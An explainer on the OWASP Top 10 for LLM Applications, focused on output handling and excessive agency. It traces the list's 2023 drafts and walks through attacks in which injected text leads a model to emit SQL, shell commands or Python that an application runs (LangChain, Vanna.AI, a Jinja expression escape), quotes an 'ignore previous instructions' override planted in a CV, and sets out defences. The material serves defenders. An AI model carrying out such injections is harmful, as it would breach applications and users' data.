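# Insecure Output Handling and Excessive Agency in the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications

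## What happens after a language model generates text

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications is a ranked list of security risks in software that sends prompts to a large language model (LLM) and uses the text it returns, such as a customer-service chatbot or an assistant that reads and answers email. Prompt injection, which is text that makes a model depart from its developer's instructions, has ranked first in every edition. Some other entries concern what happens after the model generates text, when another program displays it, runs it or acts on it. The two that have remained on the list are insecure output handling and excessive agency. A related entry, insecure plugin design, appeared only in the first edition.

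OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is an online community that produces free articles, tools and guidance on software security. A US non-profit, the OWASP Foundation, supports its projects (OWASP, 2024). Its original Top 10, on web applications, dates from 2003. The LLM list followed twenty years later, after nearly 500 experts had proposed and voted on candidate risks. OWASP wrote it for the developers, data scientists and security experts who design and build LLM applications (OWASP, 2023), and later added architects and chief information security officers to the audience (OWASP, 2026). The list has had three editions: 2023 (version 1.0 in August, version 1.1 in October), 2025 (released in November 2024) and 2026 (released in August 2026).

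A Top 10 of this kind is "primarily an awareness document", as OWASP says of its web list, rather than a standard or a test plan. OWASP calls the web list the bare minimum for organisations that use it as a coding or testing standard anyway. The entries name risks, and testers cannot always check for a risk. For example, most forms of testing cannot check for insecure design, an entry in the 2021 web list. OWASP discourages anyone from claiming that a product covers the whole list.

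The LLM Top 10 imposes no rules or certification requirements, according to *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools. A vendor's statement that its product "complies with" the list therefore has no fixed meaning. Testable requirements are in a separate OWASP document, the AI Security Verification Standard, which contains 191 of them, such as verifying that an agent's identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule. OWASP's comparison of the two documents gives the focus of the Top 10 as "Awareness of top LLM risks". Repeatable test cases are in a third document, the AI Testing Guide, which OWASP (2025) released in November of that year.

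### One request, step by step

Suppose a software company gives its staff an assistant with access to the company's issue tracker, and an employee asks what issue 2 is about. The application builds a prompt from the employee's question, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of any functions the model may call and, often, documents retrieved because they look relevant. The model receives all of this as a single sequence of text.

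A language model takes in text and returns text. It predicts the next token, a word or a piece of a word, from the text so far, and repeats this until the answer is complete. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains that the model makes no inherent distinction between instructions and data. If its input contains a developer's rules, an employee's question and a stranger's bug report, it predicts the next token from all three together.

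A language model's text takes effect only through the code around the model. If the model writes a command to delete a database, nothing is deleted unless that code runs the command. What the code does with the text varies considerably between applications.

The simplest option is to show the text to the employee. But a chat window in a browser usually turns the model's text into a formatted page, and the browser will normally run a script in that page.

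The application can also pass the text to another downstream component (any program that receives the model's output). The risky ones are interpreters, which treat some text as instructions. Examples include a database engine that executes SQL, the usual language for database queries, an operating system's command shell, and the part of a browser that renders HTML. If the assistant answers "how many issues did we close in May?" by running a SQL query written by the model, the database will do whatever the query says, within the limits of the application's database account.

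The application may instead read the text as a tool call. A tool is a function that the application lets the model call (a "plugin" in the 2023 edition and an "extension" in the 2025 edition). Aalto University's course page *Tools, Agents, and Workflow Automation* has an example that fits the issue tracker, in which the model generates a few lines of structured text with the function name `get_issue_by_id` and an argument that sets the issue number to 2. The model does nothing more than generate those lines. The application must still parse the arguments, validate them and decide whether to run the call. The course describes this separation as one of the main safeguards in systems that use tools.

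When a model calls a tool, the developer's application runs the code, according to documentation from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes five steps. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of available tools, and the model returns a tool call. The application then runs its own code with the input from that call and sends the result back to the model with the earlier material. The model uses it to write an answer for the user, which in OpenAI's example is a sentence giving the temperature in Paris. Anthropic's documentation explains that every call has to be a round trip because the model can't run the developer's code.

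Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* distinguishes client tools, which run in the developer's application, from server tools such as web search, which run on Anthropic's infrastructure. With a server tool, the model still only emits text, but the provider's code acts on that text. The call has usually finished by the time the developer's application sees it, so the developer usually cannot inspect it beforehand.

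An agent is an application in which the model chooses which tools to call, often over many steps. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes agents as making repeated calls to a model and using earlier output to direct later calls. In the issue tracker, once a tool has fetched the text of issue 2, that text goes into the next prompt and can affect which tool the model calls after that. Agents have become much more common since the list first appeared. In OWASP's (2026) announcement of the newest edition, the list's founder, Steve Wilson, described a move from models that generate content to agents that act autonomously, and said that security should assume AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled".

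### How a stranger's text becomes the application's action

Prompt injection is direct when the person using the application types the hostile text, and indirect when the text arrives in content that the model reads, such as an email, a web page or, in the running example, a bug report from a member of the public. David C describes a recruiter's system that uses a model to score each CV against the job's requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The candidate can do this without access to the system. OWASP noted in 2023 that the line doesn't have to be visible to a human reader, as long as the model processes it.

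The application is then what security engineers have long called a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority tricks into using it on their behalf. The assistant is allowed to read and edit every issue in the tracker, but the stranger who filed the bug report is not. If the report's text leads the model to emit a call that edits other people's issues, and the application runs the call, the stranger has used the assistant's authority to make those edits.

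David C argues that developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable". A developer can send a database the fixed part of a query separately from user-supplied values, so the engine never reads those values as commands. Prompts have no equivalent. Training a model to prioritise the developer's instructions, or marking external content as data, makes a successful attack less likely but does not rule it out. The 2023 edition similarly says that there is no foolproof prevention within the model.

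The stage after generation deserves separate attention mainly because, if some hostile prompts will always get through, the damage depends on what the surrounding code lets the resulting text do. David C describes the worst case as equivalent to giving the attacker direct access to the application's tools, and recommends safeguards in ordinary deterministic code that limit what the system can do. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the 2026 edition similarly advises assuming that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and constraining both what the model may do and what its outputs may reach.

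A model can cause harm without an attacker. It can misread an ambiguous request or invent a detail, and if it then passes a wrong argument to a deletion call, the call destroys the same records as it would in an attack.

### Familiar attacks and familiar defences

Much of the harm at this stage takes forms that web developers knew long before language models. Four of them recur throughout the OWASP entries:

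- Cross-site scripting (XSS): an attacker gets a script to run in another person's browser as if it were part of the site that person is visiting.
- SQL injection: an attacker's text becomes part of a database command, and can read or change data that the attacker has no right to touch.
- Server-side request forgery (SSRF): an attacker makes a server send requests to addresses of the attacker's choosing, often inside a network that outsiders cannot reach.
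- Remote code execution: an attacker runs code on someone else's machine.

When an application passes a language model's output to other systems, a person who can influence the prompt in effect gains indirect access to those systems. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* traces remote code execution to applications that put model output straight into a system shell, and cross-site scripting to browsers that interpret JavaScript or Markdown from the model. It traces SQL injection to applications that run model-written queries without separating commands from values. It also lists server-side request forgery as a possible result on backend systems.

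Output encoding, a common defence, rewrites characters so that an interpreter treats text as data and not as instructions. In HTML, a less-than sign opens a tag. Encoding replaces it with a code that the browser displays as a less-than sign, so a script in the output appears on the page as text instead of running. The right encoding depends on the interpreter. An apostrophe has no special meaning in the body of a web page but can end a text value in a SQL query, so the 2025 edition recommends encoding suited to where the output will go.

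Least privilege is the rule that a component gets only the access its task requires. An assistant that summarises issues should connect to the issue tracker with an account that can read but not delete them. The model may still emit a deletion call, but the tracker will reject it.

Neither defence can replace the other, because a well-formed call can delete the wrong records even when output is encoded, and a read-only account doesn't stop a script from running in the employee's browser.

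### The three entries and their ranks

In the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, improper output handling, which the 2023 edition called insecure output handling, means passing a model's output to a downstream component without adequately checking or encoding it. Excessive agency means giving an LLM application more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs, which lets a bad output lead to a damaging action. Insecure plugin design, which appeared only in the 2023 edition, covered plugins that accept unchecked input or lack proper access control.

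The issue tracker can go wrong in all of these ways. If the assistant's summary of issue 2 contains a live script and the employee's browser runs it, the fault is in output handling. If the assistant only needed to read issues but could also delete them, it had excessive agency. If its search function accepted a raw fragment of SQL when it needed only an issue number, it had the flaw that the plugin entry described. The categories overlap because a single attack can exploit several of these faults.

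Their positions have changed considerably over three editions:

| Entry | 2023 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure (later improper) output handling | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Insecure plugin design | 7 | no entry | no entry |

According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2026 edition kept its predecessor's ten categories but reordered eight of them. Prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure stayed first and second, as the full ranking in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* confirms. Excessive agency is now third, and improper output handling is tenth, down from second in 2023. A rank only compares one risk with the other nine, so this fall does not establish that unsafe handling of model output has become rarer or less harmful, and an application that runs model-written commands unchecked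 is as exposed as it was in 2023.

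## How the 2023 drafts separated output and action from prompt injection

The first draft of the list, from spring 2023, had no entry for insecure output handling or excessive agency. OWASP added both in version 0.5, on 1 July 2023. Excessive agency was separate from prompt injection from the start, but OWASP classed insecure output handling as a kind of prompt injection until version 1.0, a month later.

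### The first draft

Steve Wilson wrote version 0.1 alone over one weekend, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*. He was then chief product officer of Contrast Security, an application security company, and had found very little organised research on LLM weaknesses. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a chapter of his later O'Reilly book, describes how he wrote the draft. He collected research papers and blog posts and used ChatGPT to summarise them, then gave it a few entries from OWASP's web list and asked it to draft a Top 10 for LLMs in a similar format. Wilson sent the result to Jeff Williams, Contrast's chief technology officer and the author of the original web list, without mentioning that ChatGPT had generated most of it. Williams encouraged him, and the OWASP Foundation approved the project in May.

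Security Boulevard's *OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* summarised the draft's ten entries. Four of them covered ground that OWASP later divided between output handling, plugins and excessive agency:

- Inadequate sandboxing: without enough isolation, a model can open a system to exploitation and unauthorised access.
- Unauthorized code execution: an attacker exploits a model to execute malicious code, commands or actions.
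- SSRF vulnerabilities: a model makes unintended requests or reaches restricted resources.
- Insufficient access controls: unauthorised users can interact with a system.

Code execution and request forgery are outcomes, whereas sandboxing and access control are protections that a developer may have left out, so one bug could fit several entries. Suppose the issue-tracker assistant passes a model-written command to a shell, and the command fetches a page from the company's internal network. That is both unauthorised code execution and request forgery, and a sandbox might have contained it. No entry covered the mistake itself, which was running the command without checking it. The summaries also describe the model, not the application, as executing code and sending requests.

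Security Boulevard pointed out that the headings on SSRF and insufficient access controls resemble entries in OWASP's lists for web applications and for APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another. This may be because Wilson had given ChatGPT web vulnerabilities as a pattern.

### How the group chose ten entries

Wilson had expected ten or fifteen people to take an interest, but 260 soon signed up. He told Security Boulevard that the group had set an eight-week plan because software teams had so little guidance. He also expected one of the biggest challenges to be getting more than 200 experts from different disciplines to agree on a list.

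According to OWASP, the members brainstormed for a month, wrote up 43 distinct threats, and cut them to ten over several rounds of voting. Infosecurity Magazine reports over 45 proposals. Some proposals went into the project's public code repository under their authors' names. OWASP's version 0.5 document (2023) links to one on insecure plugin integration by John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the technology company Kainos.

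Version 0.5 came out five weeks after the project's launch, when the group had more than 370 members, over 100 of them active. In the announcement, OWASP (2023) called the first draft a "straw man" and said the group had kept and improved half of its entries. The other entries in version 0.5 were new. Prompt injection, data leakage, overreliance and training data poisoning kept their names. The fifth entry kept was probably insufficient access controls, because version 0.5 has a similar entry called Permission Issues. Version 0.5 dropped the entries on sandboxing, code execution and SSRF, although its text on training data still referred to "Inadequate Sandboxing" as LLM03.

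The group ranked the entries by judgement, considering how sophisticated each vulnerability was and how it related to the ways people use LLM tools, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Sotiropoulos explained that prompt injection came first because developers face it whatever model they use and however they use it, and that insecure plugin design ranked lower because it affects only applications with plugins. He did not discuss output handling or excessive agency, but the same reasoning suggests that output handling would rank high, since almost every application passes the model's text to something, and excessive agency low, since a model without tools has little agency to limit.

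Members did not yet have systematic data on attacks. After version 1.1 came out, Wilson said in Security Boulevard's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM update bridges the gap* (2023) that the project would gather data more rigorously to show how likely and severe the risks were. He expected this to "almost certainly redefine some of the categories". The 2023 ranks are therefore best read as an opinion that a large group of specialists formed within a few months.

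### Version 0.5: output handling as a type of prompt injection

In version 0.5, OWASP defined insecure output handling as "a type of prompt injection vulnerability" that arises when a plugin or application "blindly accepts" a model's output and passes it directly to backend, privileged or client-side functions. The possible results included cross-site scripting, SSRF and remote code execution. The first draft had listed the last two under separate headings, but version 0.5 treated them as consequences of a single fault in the plugin or application.

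The definition also linked the risk to prompt injection, because a prompt can control what the model generates. All three attack scenarios involved an attacker. In one, an application passed a chatbot's response to a function that executes system commands. In another, an instruction injected into a web page led a summarising tool to send out sensitive content. In the last, a malicious user got the model to return a script.

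The prevention advice, however, did not depend on recognising hostile prompts. OWASP told developers to treat the model like any other user, validate its responses before they reach backend functions, and encode the output returned to users. OWASP was already treating unsafe output as a separate problem in its advice, but not yet in its definition.

The same draft introduced excessive agency. OWASP wrote that an unrestricted model could take undesirable actions whatever the root cause, and gave hallucination, prompt injection and badly written but harmless prompts as examples. It compared trusting a model to restrict itself to relying on client-side validation, which web developers avoid because those checks run in the user's own browser and the user can bypass them. OWASP argued that developers should instead build the controls into the APIs of the systems the model calls.

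Two further entries covered plugins. Permission Issues concerned applications that fail to track authorization between plugins, and Insecure Plugins concerned plugins that accept free-form text. The entries still overlapped. A hijacked assistant deletes emails in the prompt injection entry, sends an inbox to an attacker in Permission Issues, and sends spam in Excessive Agency. Each example could reasonably have gone under any of the three headings.

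Infosecurity Magazine reported that the US Department of Health and Human Services had already referred to version 0.5 of the draft in a July advisory on AI and cybersecurity in the health sector.

### Version 0.9: the merged plugin entry

OWASP issued version 0.9 later in July as a release candidate. According to OWASP (2023), the group had over 440 members by then, and a dedicated sub-team of at least 12 experts had examined each entry. Version 0.9 kept the definition of insecure output handling from version 0.5, including the phrase that made it a type of prompt injection.

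According to the introduction to version 0.9, the group merged two entries into one and added another that had narrowly missed the previous draft. The introduction does not name these entries, but a comparison of the two lists identifies them. Model Theft was added, and Permission Issues and Insecure Plugins were merged into Insecure Plugin Design. The merged entry covers both insecure inputs and insufficient access control, and it ranks seventh, whereas Insecure Plugins ranked tenth. Data Leakage was renamed Sensitive Information Disclosure.

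The version 1.0 slides from OWASP (2023) confirm the merger. Their examples for Insecure Plugin Design include one from Insecure Plugins, plugins that accept raw SQL, and one taken almost word for word from Permission Issues, authentication without explicit authorization to a particular plugin.

OWASP also changed its description of excessive agency. Version 0.5 had described a model acting "without restriction", and OWASP now gave three causes: excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. All three result from developers' choices, so developers could look for them before anything went wrong.

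In version 0.9, OWASP added the term "confused deputy" to the prompt injection entry, along with a note recommending controls outside the model to limit the impact of an attack. Checking the model's output before using it is one such control, but version 0.9 still classed a failure to apply such controls as a type of prompt injection.

### Version 1.0: prompt injection leaves the definition

Version 1.0, which OWASP published on 1 August 2023, no longer contained the phrase. OWASP's slides from that date define insecure output handling as a vulnerability that arises when "a downstream component blindly accepts" a model's output without proper scrutiny. The full entry, *LLM02*, has the same definition and later lists prompt injection as one of two conditions that can increase the impact. The other is an application that gives the model more privileges than its users should have.

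| Version | Date | The fault, as defined | Place of prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 July 2023 | A plugin or application "blindly accepts" output | The fault is a type of it |
| 0.9 | July 2023 | Same as 0.5 | Same as 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 1 August 2023 | A downstream component "blindly accepts" output | A condition that can make the impact worse |
| 1.1 | 16 October 2023 | "Insufficient validation, sanitization, and handling" of output before it goes downstream | Same as 1.0 |

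Under the old definition, whether an application had the flaw seemed to depend on whether someone could attack the model, while under the new one it depends on what the application does with the model's output. Suppose a customer reports a scripting bug in good faith, and an employee asks the issue-tracker assistant to explain it. The model's answer includes the sample code from the report. If the chat page inserts the answer without encoding it, the employee's browser may run the sample. The application has the flaw even though nobody injected a prompt and the model answered correctly.

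Version 1.0 also has a scenario in *LLM02* that was not in version 0.5 and fits the old definition poorly. A user asks a chat feature for a query to delete all the tables in a database, and if nobody scrutinises the query that the model writes, the tables are deleted. The user may well be malicious, but the scenario contains no hidden instruction or trick. The model does what the user asked, and the damage occurs because an application runs the query.

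The new definition also makes it clearer that developers can repair the flaw with ordinary work in their application's own code, such as encoding text before a browser displays it or refusing to pass model-written text to a shell. These measures also protect against output that no prompt filter would have flagged, such as the sample code in the bug report. OWASP had told developers, most of whom do not train the model, that prompt injection had no reliable cure inside it. If insecure output handling were classed as a type of prompt injection, they could conclude that it was just as hard to remove, or that a better filter on incoming prompts would fix it.

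The older wording had some basis. Outsiders often exploit unsafe output handling through prompt injection, and OWASP kept the sentence about prompts controlling a model's output in every version that year. Listing injection as an aggravating condition preserves this connection but no longer implies that the attack and the weakness have the same remedy.

The version 1.1 introduction describes how the group made the list, and the project's September newsletter (OWASP, 2023) describes how it was revising the text, but neither explains why the group removed the phrase. Two plausible reasons are the mismatch between the old definition and its own remedies, and the example of excessive agency, which had applied regardless of cause since July. The newsletter does show that members were considering what kind of thing the list contained, although only after version 1.0. Jason Ross, who led the work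 on style, had started a discussion on whether to call the entries "vulnerabilities" or "risks".

The text on excessive agency had also become more explicit by version 1.0. *LLM08* describes damaging actions that follow from a model's unexpected or ambiguous output, whatever caused the model to malfunction, and adds a malicious plugin and a poorly performing model to the possible causes. Neither this definition nor the one for insecure output handling now required an attack.

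### Version 1.1 and the overlaps that remained

Ads Dawson of the AI company Cohere led the work on version 1.1, which came out on 16 October. According to OWASP, the volunteers spent a first sprint on typos and inconsistencies and a second on amendments that community members had proposed through GitHub. OWASP's October newsletter (2023) lists 55 closed issues and 17 pull requests (proposed changes to the text). It describes the release as fixing typos, grammar and inconsistencies, which understates the changes. OWASP's *Announcing the LLM Top 10 version 1.1 Update* (2023) also mentions streamlined definitions and clearer differences between related risks, and the entry on output handling had changed in both respects.

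OWASP now defined insecure output handling as insufficient validation, sanitization (removing or neutralising the dangerous parts of a text) and handling of a model's output before it goes to other components. In version 1.0, the fault lay with a downstream component that accepted too much. The new wording concerns a check before the output reaches that component, so the fault lies more directly with the application that sends it. However, the version 1.1 slides from OWASP (2023) kept the older sentence about a downstream component, which left two official definitions in circulation that autumn.

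In a new paragraph, OWASP distinguished insecure output handling, which concerns model output before it goes downstream, from overreliance, the broader risk that people or systems trust the output's accuracy and appropriateness without enough oversight. If the assistant wrongly reports that issue 2 is closed, the employee who believes it is overrelying on the model. Encoding the report would not help, because its text is harmless to a browser. A correct answer can still contain a live script, and checking the answer's facts would not stop the script from running.

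The examples still showed traces of the older view. In one scenario from the version 1.1 entry, an attacker submits a prompt that makes the model return a script, which then runs in a victim's browser. OWASP begins by saying that the application does not sanitize its output, but ends by blaming "insufficient validation of prompts". Encoding the output, which the entry itself recommends, would stop the script even if nobody had checked the prompt.

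Readers had also been confusing output handling with excessive agency, which was the only reason Wilson gave publicly at the time for the version 1.1 changes. He told Security Boulevard that the two entries "used some similar examples, although different vulnerabilities were at their core". He did not say which examples, but version 1.0 has a likely pair, both of which end with a shell running an unintended command. In *LLM02*, an application passes a chatbot's response to an internal function that executes system commands. In *LLM08*, a plugin meant to run one particular shell command fails to block others.

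In version 1.1, OWASP replaced the chatbot example with one that is hardly easier to classify. A chatbot uses a plugin that also offers administrative functions meant for a separate, privileged model. The chatbot's model passes its response to the plugin without validation, and the plugin shuts down for maintenance. OWASP presents this as insecure output handling, and the missing validation is a fault. But the chatbot could also reach functions it did not need, which OWASP counts as excessive agency. The developer could prevent the shutdown by validating the response, or by giving the chatbot a plugin without the administrative functions.

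## Model output run as code, commands or database queries

In both the 2023 and 2025 editions, OWASP's first example of unsafe output handling is an application that passes a model's output directly to a system shell or to a function such as `exec` or `eval`. In Python and some other languages, these two functions run text as program code. The same problem arises when an application runs database queries that a model has written.

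*Generative AI Models* (2024), a report on risks for industry and public authorities, describes a web application that solves mathematical problems. A user types a problem in ordinary language, the model writes code to solve it, and the application runs the code. An attacker instead words the input so that the model writes code to encrypt a connected database or to return its contents. The attack has four steps:

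1. Text that the attacker can influence enters the prompt, either directly or in a document or database record that the model reads.
2. The model emits code, a shell command or a query.
3. The application passes this text to an interpreter without checking what it would do.
4. The interpreter runs it with the application's rights, which often cover files, passwords and internal network addresses that the attacker could not otherwise reach.

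Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, argue that the model usually carries the attacker's influence to a component that was already unsafe to use with untrusted text, rather than creating the vulnerability itself. Going through a model still changes the attack, because the attacker can write a plain sentence instead of code, and many different sentences can lead to the same code. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, conclude that it is very difficult to protect an application comprehensively at the prompt level. A check at step 3 is easier to define, because the application can inspect the exact text that is about to run.

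The flaw in the maths example existed in real software before OWASP started its list. LangChain, a widely used framework for building LLM applications, had a component called LLMMathChain. According to MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, prompt injection could make this component run arbitrary code through Python's `exec`. The entry covers LangChain versions up to 0.0.131 and dates from 5 April 2023, the month before the OWASP Foundation approved the Top 10 project. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), the record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw's severity as 9.8 out of 10. In August, GitLab's *CVE-2023-38896* (2023) reported arbitrary code execution through two other LangChain functions, one of them `from_math_prompt`.

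For calculations, an evaluator that accepts only numbers and arithmetic operators can often replace full Python, and it gives an attacker no access to files or commands. However, some expression evaluators can do more than their names suggest. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 flaw in Langroid, another framework (CVE-2025-46725). An attacker could induce the model to put a malicious expression in one field of a structured query plan. Langroid evaluated that field with `pandas.eval()`, a function for calculations on tables of data, which could let the attacker run arbitrary commands on the host. Checking that the plan had the right fields would not have prevented this, because the danger was in what one field contained.

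### A chat feature that turns questions into SQL

Suppose the issue tracker holds issues from several projects, and employees may see only those of their own project. A developer adds a chat feature that answers questions such as "which issues did we close in May?":

```
function answer(question, user):
    sql  = model("Write a SQL query that answers: " + question)
    rows = full_access_connection.run(sql)
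    return model("Answer this question: " + question
                 + " using these rows: " + rows)
```

When an employee asks a legitimate question, the model writes a suitable `SELECT` statement, which reads data. If an employee asks it to delete all issues, the model may write a `DELETE` statement, and the same line of code will run it. A request for another project's issues also succeeds, because the code never uses the `user` value it receives.

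Early chatbots built on LangChain worked in much the same way. To test them, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues built a job advertisement site with a chatbot, using LangChain 0.0.189 and a PostgreSQL database (*From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, 2023). They gave the chatbot's database connection full rights so that the model was the only safeguard. They then tried seven attacks, 30 times each, with the chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

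With LangChain's default prompt, an attacker's plain requests to drop a table, change someone's phone number or dump the table of users succeeded in every run.

The researchers next told the model in the prompt to perform only `SELECT` operations. A message telling it to ignore its instructions and drop the users table failed. But a longer message, which included a fabricated record of the same command having already run successfully and then repeated the command, succeeded every time. The researchers also told the model to return only the current user's data, but an attacker got around this by claiming to be user 2. Pedro and colleagues knew of no way to write a prompt that is provably secure against all inputs.

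An attacker could also succeed without using the chatbot, by hiding instructions in a job advertisement. This was tested on a version of the chatbot that could run several queries. When another person asked for the descriptions of all jobs, the chatbot read the advertisement, replaced a named user's email address with the attacker's, and then answered the question. This worked in all 30 runs. Changing the address would let the attacker take over that user's account.

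The group repeated the attacks with six other models, two of which were too unreliable for some of the tests. GPT-4 resisted best, and the researchers could not reproduce the email attack on it. On PaLM 2 and Llama 2, the attack changed the address, but the model either revealed the change in its answer or kept repeating the update. All these models are now obsolete, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest. The unsafe code above would still run a current model's mistaken queries with the same access to the database.

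### Putting values into a fixed statement

The safest repair is for the developer to write the SQL and let the model supply only a few values:

```
function answer(question, user):
    form = parse_json(model("Return status, from_date and to_date for: "
                            + question))
    require form.status is "open" or "closed"
    require form.from_date and form.to_date are valid dates
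    rows = read_only_connection.run(
        "SELECT id, title FROM issues
         WHERE status = ? AND changed_on BETWEEN ? AND ?
           AND project_id = ?
         LIMIT 100",
        [form.status, form.from_date, form.to_date, user.project_id])
    return as_table(rows)
```

This is a parameterized query. The question marks are placeholders for values that the application sends separately from the statement. If the model returned a status containing an apostrophe and some SQL, the check on `form.status` would reject it. Without that check, the database would search for issues with that exact status and find none.

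The project number comes from the employee's login session, so claiming to be somebody else has no effect. The function also shows the rows directly instead of asking the model to describe them. Pedro and colleagues demonstrated the risk of relying on the model's description with a job advertisement containing the false answer that there were no job postings. The simpler of their two chatbots repeated it in every run, and the other in 60% of runs. In the repaired function the model never receives the rows, but the page must still encode the titles before a browser displays them.

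This approach is less flexible. The function can list issues by status and date, but it can't identify which customer reports the most bugs until a developer adds a form for that question.

In the 2025 edition, OWASP recommends parameterized queries for all database operations that involve model output. These work well when the model only supplies values for a fixed statement, but they do little when the model writes the statement itself. If the model writes `DELETE FROM issues`, there is no value to separate from the command, and the database will delete the issues even if the application sends the command as a prepared statement.

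Placeholders also cannot stand for table names, column names or keywords. If the model chooses which column to sort by, the application should look up that choice in a list of permitted columns and insert the name from the list.

### Checking a statement that the model wrote

Some products have to answer questions that nobody foresaw, so the model must write the query. The application then needs to check the statement before running it and limit what the database will allow:

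```
function answer_free_form(question, user):
    sql  = model("Write one SELECT query that answers: " + question)
    tree = sql_parser.parse(sql)
    require tree is exactly one SELECT statement
    require every table in tree is "issues"
    require every function in tree is "count", "min" or "max"
    tree = replace "issues" in tree with
           (SELECT * FROM issues WHERE project_id = user.project_id)
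    rows = read_only_connection.run(tree.to_sql(),
                                    max_rows = 100, timeout = 2 seconds)
    return as_table(rows)
```

The parser breaks the query into its parts, and the application accepts only parts on its allowlist. A list of forbidden words would be less reliable because a filter for "DELETE" would miss `TRUNCATE`, which also empties a table, and would block a harmless search for issues about a delete button. The allowlist also covers functions, since a `SELECT` statement can call database functions that do more than read a table, such as making the server wait. A parser can still misread a query if its version of SQL differs from the database's. Such a mismatch is less dangerous if the application runs a query rebuilt from the parsed parts instead of the model's original text.

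The replacement step, which Pedro and colleagues call query rewriting, limits which rows the query can read. An inner query first selects the rows that the employee may see, and the model's query runs only on those. PostgreSQL can enforce a similar rule through row-level security, but the developer must then make sure that a model-written query cannot change the setting that identifies the current user.

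A read-only database role still prevents changes to the data if the parser misses something. Pedro and colleagues gave the chatbot a separate role that could run only `SELECT` statements, while the rest of the site kept its normal access. The database then refused every attempt to drop a table or change a record, including the one hidden in a job advertisement. But a read-only role lets the chatbot read everything in the tables it can open, so it does not stop one user from seeing another's data.

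Row and time limits reduce the damage from an oversized query. LangChain's default prompt had told the model to request no more than a set number of results, but only the application or the database can enforce a limit. Even an enforced limit mostly contains accidents and slows theft, because an attacker can send many queries or, if the allowlist permits it, use a function that joins a whole column into one row.

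Pedro and colleagues tested four defences on a bookshop application with about two million reviews, again using GPT-3.5:

| Defence | What it stopped | Average time added |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only database role | Deleting tables and changing records | Negligible |
| Query rewriting | Reading other users' data | 1.87 milliseconds |
| Loading the user's own data into the prompt in advance | Reading other users' data | 0.7 milliseconds |
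| A second model that inspects query results | Instructions hidden in database records | About 0.4 seconds |

Together the four defences stopped all seven attacks, though they were designed with those attacks in mind. Loading the user's data in advance removes the need to query for it, but becomes expensive when there is a lot of data. The inspecting model is the weakest of the four because an attacker might inject instructions into it too. It still helps against planted text that only changes an answer, which a read-only role cannot prevent.

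### Vanna.AI: a harmless query that led to code execution

An application may check the model's SQL correctly and still run an attacker's code in another feature. Vanna.AI is a Python library that turns questions into SQL. The software security company JFrog expected to find SQL injection in it, but found a more serious problem in its charting feature.

JFrog's *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024) describes how the Vanna library runs SQL and Python written by a model. Vanna first prompts a model to write a SQL query and runs it. In a second prompt, it sends the model the question, the query and a description of the result, and requests Python code to draw a chart. It then passes that code to `exec`.

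JFrog's researchers asked for a query that selects a piece of text. The text contained an instruction for the model to add a line of Python at the beginning of every answer. As SQL, the query was valid and harmless, because it only returned the text. The text then entered the second prompt as part of the query, the model added the line to its chart code, and `exec` ran it. The researchers' line listed the files in the current directory, but they could have inserted any Python code.

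A rule that permits only `SELECT` statements would have accepted this query, and a read-only database role would not have stopped the attack, since it did not change the database. The application also needed to treat the second output as untrusted, even though most of the prompt that produced it came from the library's own code.

According to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2024-5565*, the flaw affected applications that passed external input to the library's `ask` method with charts switched on, which was the default. Developers who only wanted SQL answers could therefore expose their applications without choosing the chart feature. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-5565* (2024) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.1.

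Vanna's maintainer responded with a guide to hardening the library. JFrog advised developers to check outputs and isolate the environment where code runs, rather than rely on instructions in the prompt. A second researcher, Tong Liu, reported the flaw independently and, in Vulners' *CVE-2024-5826 Remote Code Execution via Prompt Injection in vanna-ai/vanna*, gave the root cause as the lack of a sandbox for model-written code.

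### Running generated code in a sandbox

A feature that draws any chart a user describes probably needs a full programming language, which a short allowlist can't cover. The application should then run the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a separate virtual machine or a tightly restricted container. A good sandbox contains only the data needed for the current request and holds no passwords. It has no network access, limits time and memory, and is deleted when the job finishes.

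Removing dangerous functions from Python while running the code in the same process is a much weaker measure. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an attack, from earlier research, on an application that passed a model's response to Jinja, a template engine that fills in pages and evaluates any expressions between double braces. The attacker got the model to return an expression that started from an empty string and moved through Python's object hierarchy to an object that could run operating system commands. The expression imported nothing, so a filter for `import` would have missed it.

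Liu and colleagues warned in 2023 that conventional sandboxes can be too large for lightweight applications, and that strict limits may break a framework's features. The second problem is harder to avoid because a data assistant that can't download packages may fail at legitimate work, while one with open network access can send data to an attacker.

A sandbox also cannot protect the data the developer puts inside it. If the code can read a table of salaries to draw a chart of averages, it can also print the individual salaries. Isolation does not prevent the code from producing a wrong chart either. Flaws in the sandbox may let code escape, so a separate virtual machine is usually a stronger boundary than a container that shares the host's operating system kernel.

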